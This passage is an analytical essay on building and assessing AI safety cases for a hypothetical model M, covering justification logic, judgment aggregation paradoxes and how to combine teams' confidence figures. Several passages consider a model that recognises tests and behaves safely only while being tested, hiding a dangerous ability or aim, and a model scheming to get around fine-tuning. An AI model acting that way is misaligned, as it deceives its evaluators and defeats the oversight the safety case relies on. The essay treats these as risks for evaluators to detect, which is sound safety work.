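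This gives "reconstructable" an exact meaning. A claim *F* in a safety case is reconstructable if the record contains a term *t*, built by stated rules from named findings and assumptions, such that *t*:*F*. The simplest systems can prove that a claim has a justification only conditionally, in the form "if *x* justifies *A* and *y* justifies *B*, then *t* justifies *F*". This suits a safety case, where the integrator takes the teams' findings as given and is responsible for what she builds from them.

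Let *u* be the threat modellers' finding that if M's ability is limited, then if the safeguards stop most misuse, the added risk is small. Let *c* now stand for the capability team's finding and *g* for the safeguards team's. The term for the top claim is then (*u*·*c*)·*g*, which does not include the monitoring team's finding, *m*. If the threat modellers had assumed prompt detection, the term would have to be ((*u*·*c*)·*g*)·*m*. Writing out the term would therefore force the integrator to ask whether they had assumed it, which the original case left unanswered. The rule also requires formulas to match exactly. If *c* justifies "the bare model's ability is limited" and *u* begins with "if the product's ability is limited", she cannot apply *u* to *c*.

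But the logic doesn't assess whether a reason is any good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it gives rules for statements of the form "*t* justifies *F*" but doesn't analyse what they mean. In M's case, *u* stands for the eight specialists' verdict. The term shows exactly where that verdict enters the argument, but not the unrecorded discussion behind it.

Versions of justification logic for several parties can also describe this position. In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that she knows a secret, such as a password, without revealing it. Logicians write that the verifier then has a justification for "the prover knows *F*" but, for every term *t*, has no justification for "*t* is the prover's reason for *F*". An integrator who defers to the eight specialists has a similar but weaker kind of justification, because a cryptographic protocol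 makes it extremely hard for a prover to pass without knowing the secret.

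## Can the teams' verdicts be combined without contradiction?

Even after writing out M's argument as a chain of reasons, an integrator must decide which claims the developer accepts when its people disagree. The obvious method is to vote. Suppose three reviewers read all the evidence on M, and the developer will release M only if M's ability is limited *and* the safeguards stop most misuse.

| | M's ability is limited | The safeguards stop most misuse | Both |
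|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer is consistent, but the majority accepts each half of the claim and rejects the whole, because two reviewers accept the first half, two accept the second, and only reviewer 1 accepts both.

Majority votes on linked propositions can contradict each other. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and it is the starting point of judgment aggregation, the theory of combining several parties' yes-or-no judgments on such propositions into one set. In the best-known example, from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager, three judges decide whether a defendant broke a contract. A majority can find for the defendant on the verdict even though majority votes on whether he had the obligation and whether he broke it imply that he is liable.

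*The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) explains that majority voting can produce a contradiction whenever the claims include a "minimally inconsistent" set of three or more, meaning a set that is contradictory as a whole but becomes consistent if any one member is removed. In the reviewers' case, the set is "M's ability is limited", "the safeguards stop most misuse" and "not both". Almost any safety case contains such a set, because two premises and the denial of what they jointly imply form one.

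### List and Pettit's theorem

Other voting rules have the same problem, as List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved. They consider a group of at least two people who judge at least two separate claims, the conjunction of those claims and its negation. Each person's judgments are complete (she accepts either a claim or its negation), consistent (she never accepts both) and deductively closed (she accepts whatever follows from what she accepts). List and Pettit ask whether any rule can give the group judgments with these same properties while meeting three conditions:

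- **Universal domain.** The rule works for every possible combination of members' judgments, as long as each member is rational in the sense just described.
- **Anonymity.** All members count equally, so the result stays the same if two of them swap judgments.
- **Systematicity.** The group's judgment on a claim depends only on the members' judgments on that claim, and the same pattern of support has the same effect for every claim.

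They proved that no rule can satisfy anonymity and systematicity and always give complete, consistent verdicts. The three reviewers' verdicts show why. "M's ability is limited", "the safeguards stop most misuse" and "not both" each have two supporters, so by anonymity and systematicity the group must accept all three or none of them. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the group accepts none, completeness forces it to accept "both", which implies the first two claims, although the group did not accept them.

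The proof is simpler for an even number of people. If a fourth reviewer agrees with reviewer 1, two people accept "both" and two accept "not both". The group must then accept both of these statements, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete.

List and Pettit call systematicity the more controversial condition, but giving it up does not always help. In *The Discursive Dilemma as a Lottery Paradox*, Douven and Romeijn proved a similar theorem, under somewhat different assumptions, that also covers rules under which votes on separate claims need not be independent.

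Anonymity is an odd condition for M's developer to impose. The capability team knows far more than the monitoring team about what M can do, so nobody would want their votes on that question to count equally. A safety case normally takes each claim from the team that specialises in it.

### When each team settles its own claim

An expert right is a rule that one party's judgment on a proposition settles the group's judgment on it. In *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2004) found that expert rights lead to a different contradiction. Their example is a committee on climate change, but M's teams can easily get into the same position.

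Suppose the safeguards team accepts that the safeguards hold, because its red team had almost no success in getting around them. It doesn't think this makes the risk acceptable, because it believes experienced criminals could do serious damage with the harmless-looking answers that the safeguards allow. The threat modellers, who have studied those criminals, judge that the risk is acceptable if the safeguards hold. But they doubt that the safeguards hold, because they have seen people on a criminal forum discussing a new way around them.

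| | The safeguards hold | If they hold, the risk is acceptable | The risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards team | Yes | No | No |
| Threat-modelling team | No | Yes | No |
| Case built from each team's own claim | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each team's views are consistent, and both teams think the risk is unacceptable. An integrator who takes each claim from the team that specialises in it still gets a valid argument that the risk is acceptable. If the teams documented their work well, this argument could pass the consistency, support and recovery tests. Neither team would sign the top claim, whereas M's four teams all signed theirs, though for conflicting reasons. The integrator may never find this out, because she asked each team only about its own speciality.

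To state the general result, Dietrich and List call a person decisive on a claim if the group accepts the claim exactly when that person does, and likewise for its negation. They then ask for a rule that always gives consistent group judgments and meets three conditions:

- **Universal domain**, as before, except that members' judgments need only be complete and consistent, which already makes them deductively closed.
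- **Minimal rights.** At least two people are each decisive on at least one claim.
- **Unanimity.** The group accepts whatever every member accepts.

Such a rule exists exactly when the list of claims is not connected. A list is connected if every pair of claims is conditionally dependent. Two claims are conditionally dependent if, for some version of each (the claim or its negation), there are further claims on the list that are consistent with either version alone but not with both together. In M's case, "the risk is not acceptable" is consistent with "the safeguards hold" and with "if they hold, the risk is acceptable", but not with both together. The other two pairs work in the same way, so M's list is connected.

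The proof generalises the table. Let *p* and *q* be the two experts' claims, in the versions that clash, and let *Y* be the further claims. Since *p* and *q* are each consistent with *Y*, the first expert can accept *p* and all of *Y*, the second can accept *q* and all of *Y*, and everyone else can accept either combination. Universal domain requires the rule to handle this situation. The group must then accept *p* and *q* because of the experts' rights, and *Y* because of unanimity, but these claims together are inconsistent.

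Dietrich and List also proved the theorem for subgroups. A team is decisive on a claim if the group accepts the claim whenever all the team's members accept it, and rejects it whenever they all reject it. If the team is split, the group may accept or reject it. Even then, no rule can make two teams with no members in common each decisive on a claim, respect unanimity and always produce consistent verdicts. Giving each expert only a veto doesn't help if the group has to take a position on every claim.

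Defeaters can cause similar trouble. Li, in *A Liberal Impossibility of Abstract Argumentation*, considers experts who have the right to decide which arguments defeat which others. Two economists, Alan and Brenda, are debating whether polluting industries should move to poorer countries. There are three arguments:

- Such moves are voluntary deals that benefit both sides.
- Poorer countries accept them only because they don't know the dangers.
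- Poorer countries know the dangers, but the deals are unfair.

Both economists think that the argument from voluntary deals defeats the argument from unfairness. Brenda is the expert on whether ignorance undermines the voluntary deals, and she thinks it does. Alan is the expert on whether the poorer countries' knowledge of the dangers refutes the argument from ignorance, and he thinks it does. Each economist can say which arguments are undefeated. But if the committee adopts the shared judgment and both expert ones, the three arguments defeat each other in a circle, and nobody can say which to accept. An integrator who sends each defeater in M's case to the relevant specialist could create the same kind of circle.

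### Should the experts or the unanimous verdict win?

Dietrich and List conclude that the group has to relax either the rights or the unanimity principle. For expert rights, they think the choice depends partly on which rule is more likely to produce true judgments. They leave it open because the answer depends on how competent everyone is and how independent their judgments are.

There is a good argument for deferring to the experts in M's case. Each team rejects the top claim only because it disagrees with the other team about the other's speciality. The safeguards team rejects the threat modellers' conditional, and the threat modellers doubt the safeguards. If each team *knows* its own claim, the two teams have distributed knowledge that the risk is acceptable, and both are wrong to reject the top claim.

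But specialities usually overlap. The threat modellers read criminal forums, so they may have learned about the new way around the safeguards before the safeguards team did. The safeguards team may have watched skilled testers make good use of harmless-looking answers. Each team would then be rejecting the other's verdict because of relevant evidence that the other team, despite its expertise, has not seen.

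The table does not show which situation the developer is in, so neither rule should apply automatically. The integrator should bring the teams together and find out whether the objections are sound. Until then, the unanimous rejection should probably block the release, because a serious cyber attack is likely to do more harm than a delay.

### Ways out and what they cost

The contradiction disappears if the experts' claims are unconnected. Dietrich and List imagine people who each live on their own desert island and have rights only over questions about that island, but they concede that such cases are rare. In a safety case, the claims are meant to be connected, because each is meant to help support the top claim. If a developer stopped asking the teams about the top claim, there would be no unanimous verdict to contradict, but this would only hide the problem.

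Deference also avoids the contradiction. A member defers if she adopts the other members' judgments on the claims over which they have rights. If the threat modellers deferred to the safeguards team, they would accept that the safeguards hold and, given their own conditional, that the risk is acceptable. The two teams would then no longer both reject the top claim. Only one member has to defer, because the group can adopt all of her judgments, which are consistent, match each expert's judgments on that expert's own claims, and include everything that all members accept.

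M's integrator could be that member. She accepts each team's claim and whatever follows from those claims, so if she counts as part of the group, the rejection is not unanimous and there is no formal paradox. This solution seems too easy, because the two teams still think the release is too dangerous. It would mean more if the teams actually deferred, but then they would also stop reporting what they had noticed outside their own areas, such as the posts on the criminal forum.

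Agnosticism has a similar drawback. An agnostic member holds only views that are compatible with whatever the other experts might decide about their own claims. An agnostic safeguards team could accept that the safeguards hold, but it could not say that the risk is unacceptable, because that would commit it to rejecting the conditional. One such member is again enough to avoid a contradiction, provided that the experts' rights cannot conflict directly. The developer would have to accept gaps in its own position wherever an expert had no view, and the agnostic team could not warn anybody about the release as a whole.

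#### Voting on the premises

Under a premise-based rule, the group votes only on the premises and accepts whatever follows from them. The three reviewers, as a group, would accept that M's ability is limited and that the safeguards stop most misuse, so M would be released. This is consistent if the premises are logically independent, and has the advantage that the developer can give reasons for its conclusion.

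However, a premise-based rule can override a unanimous verdict. List and Pettit give the example of three employees who own their company and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device, such as a guard against electrocution. They will do so only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different premise, so all three vote against the sacrifice. But two of the three accept each premise, so a premise-based rule approves it. In the same way, if three reviewers of M each doubted a different premise, the rule could approve a release that all three opposed.

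It may also be unclear which claims are the premises. One reviewer might reason from strong safeguards to an acceptable risk, while another is sure from past incidents that the risk is unacceptable and infers that the safeguards are weak. List identifies two further problems. If a group settles claims one at a time and lets earlier decisions constrain later ones, whoever sets the order can influence the result. Members may also have a reason to misreport their views. Reviewer 3 believes that the safeguards stop most misuse, but opposes the release because M is too capable. By pretending to doubt the safeguards, reviewer 3 could turn the majority against that premise and block the release.

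#### Requiring more than a majority

A group can also require a minimum share of its members to accept a claim before the group does. If *k* is the size of the largest minimally inconsistent set of claims, any threshold above (*k* − 1)/*k* guarantees consistency. For the three reviewers, *k* is 3, so the threshold must be above two-thirds. The first table shows why exactly two-thirds is not enough.

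If more than two-thirds of the members accept each of three claims, fewer than a third reject any given claim, so the members who reject at least one are fewer than the whole group. At least one member therefore accepts all three. Since that member's views are consistent, the three claims must be consistent too.

The threshold rises quickly as an argument gains premises. Four claims about M show this: its ability is limited, the safeguards stop most misuse, the added risk is small if the first two claims are true, and the added risk is not small. Any three are consistent but all four are not, so *k* is 4 and the threshold is above three-quarters. If each of M's four teams has one vote, all four must accept a claim for it to pass. A case with 19 premises that are all needed for the conclusion would require a threshold above 95 per cent.

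Supermajority voting can also leave a group accepting an argument's premises but not its conclusion. Suppose seven of nine reviewers accept that M's ability is limited, and seven accept that the safeguards stop most misuse. Both claims pass the two-thirds threshold. But as few as five reviewers might accept both, in which case the group would assert each premise but not their conjunction. List and Pettit point out that the group can add whatever follows from the claims it has accepted. It would then assert a conclusion without the two-thirds support it requires for every other claim.

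A unanimity rule avoids this, because if everyone accepts some claims, everyone also accepts what follows from them. When the two teams clash, they agree only that the risk is unacceptable, so under this rule the developer would assert only that. List and Pettit worry that a group needing such wide agreement would often be unable to act.

Requiring the teams to be unanimous can leave some claims undecided, but this matters less for a safety case because the developer can hold the model back when its teams disagree. The harder problem is that every team must judge every claim. If the monitoring team lacks the expertise to judge the capability team's finding, it can either sign on trust, which adds little support, or refuse to sign, which blocks the release for no good reason.

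### Majority voting in joint papers

Scientists who write papers together also have to decide what to assert. In *A Role for Judgment Aggregation in Coauthoring Scientific Papers*, Bright, Dang and Heesen (2017) recommend that coauthors vote on each proposition and assert whatever the majority accepts. They advise against publishing if the results contradict each other or if the paper would leave out something that follows from its own claims.

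Bright and colleagues base this rule on norms that the sociologist Robert Merton described and that scientists already accept. Merton held that scientists should judge a claim without regard to who makes it, which Bright and colleagues take to mean that co-authors should count equally. He also held that no claim is exempt from scrutiny, which they take to mean that every proposition needs the same level of support, and that a proposition and its negation should be treated alike. A paper must also be consistent, but scientists don't have to answer every question or publish a paper at all. The rule can therefore do without universal domain, which is how it avoids List and Pettit's theorem. Bright and colleagues give an example of disagreement about whether to publish: in 2008, nearly a third of about 600 physicists refused to sign the paper reporting a result from a particle detector at Fermilab.

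The vote can be hypothetical. Co-authors should discuss their work as usual and use the rule to check whether the finished paper has enough support. Bright and colleagues followed the rule themselves, and state that each proposition in their paper has the support of at least two of the three. They accept that scientists may sign papers containing claims they reject. With two authors, a majority means both. Richard Lewontin later said that he did not fully agree with the more polemical parts of his 1979 paper on evolution with Stephen Jay Gould. If we take Lewontin's remark seriously, the rule implies that Gould should have published the paper alone.

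The three reject expert rights for two reasons. First, experts should be able to explain why others ought to agree with them. If they succeed, or if their colleagues simply trust them, their view will get into the paper anyway. If colleagues still have doubts after hearing the explanation, the expert's status alone should not settle the matter. Second, expert rights lead directly to Dietrich and List's contradiction.

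This is a reasonable standard for three philosophers writing together, but it suits M's developer less well. Bright and colleagues say that in very large projects, most members cannot assess the specialised parts. This counts against both requiring everyone to agree and majority voting. If the other three teams accept the threat modellers' conditional only because they trust the threat modellers, a four-to-nothing vote reflects only one informed opinion. And if three teams with little knowledge of criminals outvote the threat modellers, the result is probably worse than an expert right would have given.

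### Reporting a claim without believing it

Bright and colleagues separate what a group reports from what it believes, so they can allow authors to sign claims those authors reject. A collaboration might need near-consensus to *believe* a claim, but a paper is only a public document, and its contents need not match the group's beliefs. This separation also helps with the objection that a vote hides the values behind each judgment. They reply that even a sole author has to leave some value judgments unstated, since defending each one would require further value judgments. Where the group has explicitly discussed such judgments, it can vote on them too. For example, M's teams could vote on whether a 5 per cent success rate for the red team is low enough.

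The separation works well for the lower claims in a safety case. The integrator can write that the safeguards team found that the safeguards hold, without implying that the threat modellers agree. This is accurate, and readers know whom to question.

Bright and colleagues' proposal works badly for the top claim. They assume that current publishing norms lead to fairly good results for science as a whole, where other scientists can criticise a mistaken paper before much depends on it. But a developer publishes a safety case to justify an action, and the people at risk may have no chance to correct it beforehand. Bright and colleagues leave aside conferences that make policy recommendations, and they do not settle whether their proposal violates a norm of honesty or who is responsible for errors. Treating a claim and its negation alike is also wrong for a safety case, because the developer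 has to show that M is safe and nobody has to show that it is dangerous.

If the developer asserted that the risk was acceptable while both teams thought it was not, readers would be misled even though the argument was valid, because most would assume that the people who did the work believed the conclusion. The integrator can prevent this by showing every team the finished case, asking whether they accept the top claim, and recording their answers and reasons. A single dissent need not stop the release if someone can answer it, but it should be included in the case as a defeater. At least one person who has considered the whole argument should also believe the conclusion and sign it as her own view.

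Replacing yes-or-no verdicts with probabilities would tell the integrator more about how confident each team is, but it would not remove the conflict. Herzberg (2014) proved in *Respect for experts or respect for unanimity* that the paradox also arises when a group pools its members' probabilities. He discusses two ways to avoid it, much like Dietrich and List's. The group can consider only combinations of opinions in which the experts' rights cannot conflict, or only questions that do not all depend on one another.

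## How confident can one be in a claim that rests on several teams' findings?

Suppose each of M's four teams reports 95 per cent confidence in its finding instead of a bare verdict. How confident the integrator can be in the top claim depends on how the findings support it. If the argument needs all four, each team's doubt lowers that confidence. If any one finding would be enough on its own, one team's mistake may not affect the conclusion.

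### Claims that must all hold

We assume for now that the threat modellers took prompt detection for granted, so the top claim needs all four findings. If the findings are independent, meaning that an error in one makes errors in the others no more or less likely, the chance that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent.

Findings from one developer are unlikely to be independent, but the integrator can still set limits on the joint confidence. Each of the four findings has a 5 per cent chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false is at most 4 × 5 = 20 per cent. It reaches 20 per cent only if no two findings can be false together. If instead the findings are either all true or all false, the chance that all four are true is 95 per cent. The joint confidence therefore lies between 80 and 95 per cent, however the findings depend on one another. If the monitoring team's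 finding is only a backup and the argument needs the other three, the range is 85 to 95 per cent.

These figures are for the premises. If the argument is valid, the top claim is at least as probable as all its premises being true, and it may be more probable, because M could turn out harmless even if the red team made a mistake. Assuming independence makes little difference here, since it gives 81 per cent and the worst case is 80.

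The number of findings matters much more. With 20 findings at 95 per cent confidence each, the confidence that all of them are true is 36 per cent if they are independent, and could be as low as zero without that assumption.

D. C. Makinson described a similar problem in *The Paradox of the Preface* (1965). An author has checked and believes every statement in her book, but she admits in the preface that the book surely contains errors. Her beliefs all seem reasonable, but they cannot all be true. She is right to expect errors, because if a book makes 300 independent statements and she is 99 per cent confident in each, the chance that all of them are true is about 5 per cent.

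Some philosophers conclude that a person can rationally believe each of many claims without believing that they are all true. This is enough for the author, because a wrong date on page 40 does not undermine the rest of her book, but it doesn't help M's developer, whose top claim rests on the findings jointly. If the developer accepted any finding that reached 95 per cent, every finding in a long case could pass and the conclusion could still be badly supported. The integrator has to start by choosing how confident she wants to be in the top claim, which is partly a value judgement about inductive risk, and then work out what each team must deliver.

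### A cyber-misuse case in numbers

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, did this for part of the template by Goemans and colleagues, which argues that a model is unable to add to cyber risk. One branch of the template deals with new kinds of attack that nobody can test for in advance. It claims that the developer would detect such an attack and take the model offline within seven days, and it supports this with three narrower claims:

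- Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day.
- Staff update the safety case within five days of detection.
- The developer takes the system offline within one day of the top claim becoming false.

Each of these three has its own evidence and side-claim. Another side-claim covers the step that joins them, so the fragment has seven parts.

For illustration, Barrett and colleagues assumed that the evidence made the three claims 60, 90 and 80 per cent likely, and assigned probabilities to the side-claims too. Multiplying all the probabilities gave a confidence of about 20 per cent. The doubts added up to more than 100 per cent, so the guaranteed minimum was zero. They calculated that reaching 95 per cent for the fragment would require about 99.3 per cent confidence in each part by either method, because the seven parts can have only 5 percentage points of doubt between them.

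Barrett and colleagues think this would be very hard to achieve, especially for forecasts such as whether executives would switch off a product that earns money. The fragment is also only a small part of a full case, and they point out that even 95 per cent may be too low where the possible harm is severe.

They found two weaknesses in the method. The three claims are unlikely to be independent, since the same people and budget may serve all of them. Adding an uncertain claim also lowers the total, so a developer that breaks one vague claim into five explicit ones looks worse than one that leaves the same doubts unstated. An integrator who judged M's teams by the total alone would give them an incentive to write down fewer claims.

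Both calculations come from Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases. Its creators, Bloomfield and Rushby, no longer recommend either for general use, because the results fall steadily towards the top of the argument and hardly depend on what the argument is (*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, 2025). They now recommend choosing a formula according to how the claims work together. The table shows their example of three claims with confidence of 90, 85 and 80 per cent.

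| How the three claims support the conclusion | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, dependence unknown | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | At least 55% |
| All are needed, independent | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 61% |
| All are needed, and each is likelier once the earlier ones hold | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 76% |
| Each covers a separate, equal share of the possible problems | Average of the three | 85% |
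| All cover the same problems, and the weaker two add nothing | The highest of the three | 90% |
| All cover the same problems, independently | 1 − (0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20) | 99.7% |

So the same three numbers can give a confidence anywhere from 55 to 99.7 per cent. The teams cannot tell the integrator which row applies, because each knows only its own claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby also reworked the cyber fragment. Its claims form a chain, since staff can update the safety case within five days of detection only if somebody has detected the attack. Each of the three estimates was already conditional on the earlier steps, so multiplying them is exactly right. Leaving aside the side-claim for the joining step, the result is 22 per cent. This low figure comes from the assumed probabilities, not from a crude formula.

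### Two arguments for the same claim

M's developer might support a claim with two argument legs, or separate lines of evidence. One leg is evidence that M is too weak to help attackers much, and the other is evidence that the safeguards would be enough even if M were capable. The case then loses its support only if both legs fail. If the doubt about each leg is 10 per cent and the legs are independent, the joint doubt is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent.

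Now suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a single fault that defeats both legs. If the doubt about each leg is still 10 per cent, each also has about a 5.3 per cent chance of failing for its own reasons when the shared fault is absent. The joint doubt is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053², or about 5.3 per cent, more than five times the figure for independent legs. A third leg with the same weakness would reduce it only to about 5.01 per cent. Finding and removing the shared fault would reduce the doubt far more here than adding another leg.

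M's teams could easily have shared faults:

- **The same model version.** Both teams tested M before its last round of training, and the released version is a better hacker and easier to talk out of its refusals.
- **The same elicitation method.** Elicitation means using prompts, tools and extra training to bring out the best a model can do. If both teams used the same weak prompts, the capability team underestimated M, and the red team obtained less help than a skilled attacker would.
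- **The same list of attacks.** Both teams took their tasks from one document by the threat modellers, which left out a type of attack.
- **A model that behaves differently when tested.** If M can recognise a test, it may solve fewer attack tasks and refuse more harmful requests than it would in real use.

A model that recognised tests could hide both a dangerous ability and a harmful aim, so this fault also threatens the layered argument in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

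Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, built one of the first formal models of such arguments. In their model, a leg consists of evidence and assumptions that together support a claim. Their example has two legs based on statistical testing. Each leg has a 10 per cent chance of resting on wrong assumptions, and leaves 10 per cent doubt about the claim even if its assumptions are correct. They cautiously treat the claim as false when no leg has sound assumptions, so a single leg gives 81 per cent confidence (0.9 × 0.9).

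The benefit of the second leg depends on how likely both sets of assumptions are to fail together. Confidence stays at 81 per cent if they always fail together, but rises to 85.5 per cent if the chance of both failing is 5 per cent, and to 89.1 per cent if it is 1 per cent. These figures cannot exceed 90 per cent, because Bloomfield and Littlewood also assume that two sound legs are no better than one. When they instead assume, probably too generously, that two sound legs make the claim certain, confidence reaches 97.2 per cent if the two sets of assumptions fail independently.

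The model also shows why a team cannot make up for a doubtful assumption by collecting more of the same evidence. If there is a 10 per cent chance that M's capability team tested the wrong version, running 1,000 attack tasks instead of 100 does not reduce that chance. Only evidence that doesn't depend on the same version can help.

Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that the assumptions behind the two legs of an argument are independent. If one leg's assumptions turned out to be false, we would suspect that we didn't understand the system very well, and would trust the other leg less. They also warn that physicists were overconfident about the accuracy of physical constants despite more than a century of measurements by rival laboratories.

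It may be possible to design legs that are unlikely to fail together. For M, the red team could develop its own elicitation methods and test the final version after the capability team had finished. Bloomfield and Littlewood expect this to cost more, because a leg that can assume less needs stronger evidence.

An integrator can allow for doubt about independence by treating independence as a side-claim, as Bloomfield and Rushby do. In their example, testing gives 95 per cent confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and automated analysis of the code gives 90 per cent. If the two methods are independent, together they give 99.5 per cent. Someone who is only 90 per cent sure that the methods are different enough multiplies 99.5 by 0.9 and gets about 89.5 per cent, which is less than testing gave alone. This seems too harsh, because testing would still support the claim at 95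 per cent even if the two methods overlapped completely. Weighting the two possibilities gives 0.9 × 99.5 + 0.1 × 95, or about 99 per cent.

### When good news lowers confidence

A second successful argument can nevertheless reduce confidence in a claim. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) analysed the claim that a protection system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The system has passed thousands of tests and a mathematical check against its specification. But the specification might be wrong, and so might the standard by which testers judge the system's output. Someone who doubts one of these usually has reason to doubt the other.

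In one of their examples, each leg alone leaves a doubt of 12 per cent. The two together leave 4.5 per cent, whereas multiplying the doubts as if they were independent would give 1.4 per cent.

In another example, confidence in the system starts at 80 per cent. The mathematical check alone would raise it to 96.6 per cent, and the tests alone to 99.96 per cent. But the two together give 96.7 per cent, so a successful check makes someone who has already seen the tests *less* confident. This happens because Littlewood and Wright assume that a system always passes a check against a wrong specification. A pass therefore raises the probability that the specification is wrong from about 0.04 to 3.7 per cent, and a wrong specification makes a bad system more likely.

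M could produce the same effect in a simpler way. Suppose the integrator initially thinks M is equally likely to be harmless or dangerous. If M is harmless, it passes each safety test 90 per cent of the time, because it occasionally fails by accident. If M is dangerous, there is a one in five chance that it recognises tests and passes them all, and otherwise it passes each test only 12.5 per cent of the time. The integrator's confidence that M is harmless should be 75 per cent after one pass and 79 per cent after two, but 78 per cent after three and only 64 per cent after ten. A harmless model would probably have failed at least once in ten tests, so an unbroken record increasingly suggests that M recognises tests.

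Littlewood and Wright proved that flawless testing cannot lower confidence when the claim is that the system never fails, because a perfect system would pass every test. Likewise, if a harmless M never failed by accident, each pass would make the integrator more confident. But these tests could never raise her confidence above 83 per cent, because a dangerous M that recognised them would also pass them all.

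They admit that some of the beliefs in their more surprising example look unrealistic, and they take no position on whether experts assessing real systems would encounter the problem. They conclude more generally that nobody can work out the strength of a two-legged argument from the strengths of its legs alone. The integrator also needs to know what the legs have in common, which the teams' separate probabilities do not include.

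### When agreement is evidence

Erik Olsson's *Against Coherence* (2005) shows that when reports are independent in the usual sense and none is credible on its own, agreement among them cannot make them credible. The same limit applies to teams' findings that fit together well. Laurence BonJour had argued in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985) that enough agreement among independent reports could make them credible even in this case.

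A report multiplies the odds of a claim by the report's likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If M's red team is three times as likely to report that the safeguards hold when they do as when they don't, its report raises even odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent. A second independent report with the same ratio raises them to 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. But if each report is equally likely whether or not the claim is true, its ratio is 1, and any number of such reports leaves the odds unchanged. The METR reviewers' doubts about Anthropic's methods concern a milder case of the same problem.

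Two good reports on the same fact should usually agree, because the fact influences both, so they need to be independent only given that fact. Once we know whether the safeguards hold, learning what one team reported must not help us predict what the other will report. M's teams could work in different countries, never speak to each other and still fail this condition by testing the same outdated version.

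To get probabilities, Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. They replaced the experts with 50 instances of one language model, GPT-4o-mini, and gave them roles such as economist or futurist. On 100 forecasting questions about events after the model's training data ended, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those from the forecasting site Metaculus, meaning that they more closely matched how often events happened. Barrett and colleagues then used the panel to estimate the probabilities of eight defeaters in the cyber template. Seven were rated between 62 and 73 per cent likely, including the possibilities that developers have incentives not to shut a model down and that serious attacks stay undisclosed. The eighth, that a model schemes to get around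 fine-tuning, was rated 19 per cent likely.

The estimates typically varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points across ten repetitions of the procedure. This reproducibility is useful because an outsider can check that the developer did not invent the estimates. But the 50 instances share the same training and probably the same blind spots, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people with separate experience. The forecasting test gives reassuring evidence about the panel's general judgement but little evidence about its judgement of cyber defeaters, which nobody has yet scored.

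M's teams report on different claims that fit together, which makes the problem harder. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann analysed such cases in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). They assume that each witness reports one claim, that the witnesses are equally reliable, and that each report depends only on whether its own claim is true. Let *a*₀ be the prior probability that all the claims are true, *a*₁ that exactly one is false, *a*₂ that exactly two are false, and so on. Let *x* be the chance that a witness reports a false claim divided by the chance that the witness reports a true one, so a smaller *x* means a better witness. After all *n* reports, the probability that every claim is true is

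*a*₀ / (*a*₀ + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*ₙ*x*ⁿ).

Suppose two sets of three claims each have a 20 per cent prior chance of being entirely true. In set A, the alternatives are that one claim is false (30 per cent) or that all three are (50 per cent). In set B, the only alternative is that exactly two are false (80 per cent). After reports from good witnesses (*x* = 0.2), set A is 76 per cent likely to be entirely true and set B is 86 per cent likely. With poor witnesses (*x* = 0.8), set A is slightly more likely than set B, at 28.7 per cent to 28.1 per cent.

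Even if two sets of claims start out equally probable and come from equally reliable witnesses, how well the claims fit together does not settle which set is likelier to be true, because the answer can depend on how reliable the witnesses are. Bovens and Hartmann conclude that we can rank only some sets by coherence. Olsson proved a related result for two witnesses who give the same report, each of whom is either fully reliable or guessing. In that case, no informative measure of coherence always goes up with the probability of truth, even with everything else equal.

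Despite these results, consistency is worth checking, since a contradiction proves that something is wrong. But M's integrator shouldn't raise her confidence merely because four reports fit together. She first needs to know how likely each team would have been to report a pass if its claim were false.

### Whether to use numbers at all

The calculations may do more harm than good if so much depends on assumptions nobody can measure. In a study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 proposed methods. Five used networks of conditional probabilities, six used theories that track uncertainty separately from belief and disbelief, and one took weighted averages. Most proposals offered only a worked example with a plausible result. Two had some empirical support. One was tested in an experiment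 with 31 master's students, whose answers the researchers used both to set up the method and to assess it. The other was supported by a survey of 21 safety experts who had just watched a presentation about it.

Graydon and Holloway tried to make each method produce an absurd answer by changing its proposers' own example. They succeeded with nine. For the other three, they had no suitable example to start from. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss several of these cases:

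- **A weak claim can disappear.** If 19 of 20 supporting claims are strong and one is very weak, many methods still report high confidence.
- **The answer can depend on how someone divides the work.** Averaging one claim at 95 per cent with one at 50 gives 72.5 per cent. If the first claim becomes ten smaller ones, each at 95, the average rises to 90.9 per cent.
- **Important doubts can have almost no effect.** In one method, confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9 to 0.01 per cent, and confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0 to 86.4.

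Bloomfield and Rushby reply that reviewers should check an argument's logic and deal with its defeaters before they calculate anything. At that stage they would reject an argument with a very weak claim or a hopeless list of hazards. They also multiply by the confidence in a side-claim, so doubt about a side-claim would have its full effect. They call the example with ten smaller claims contrived, because each part of a divided test campaign would deserve less confidence than the whole.

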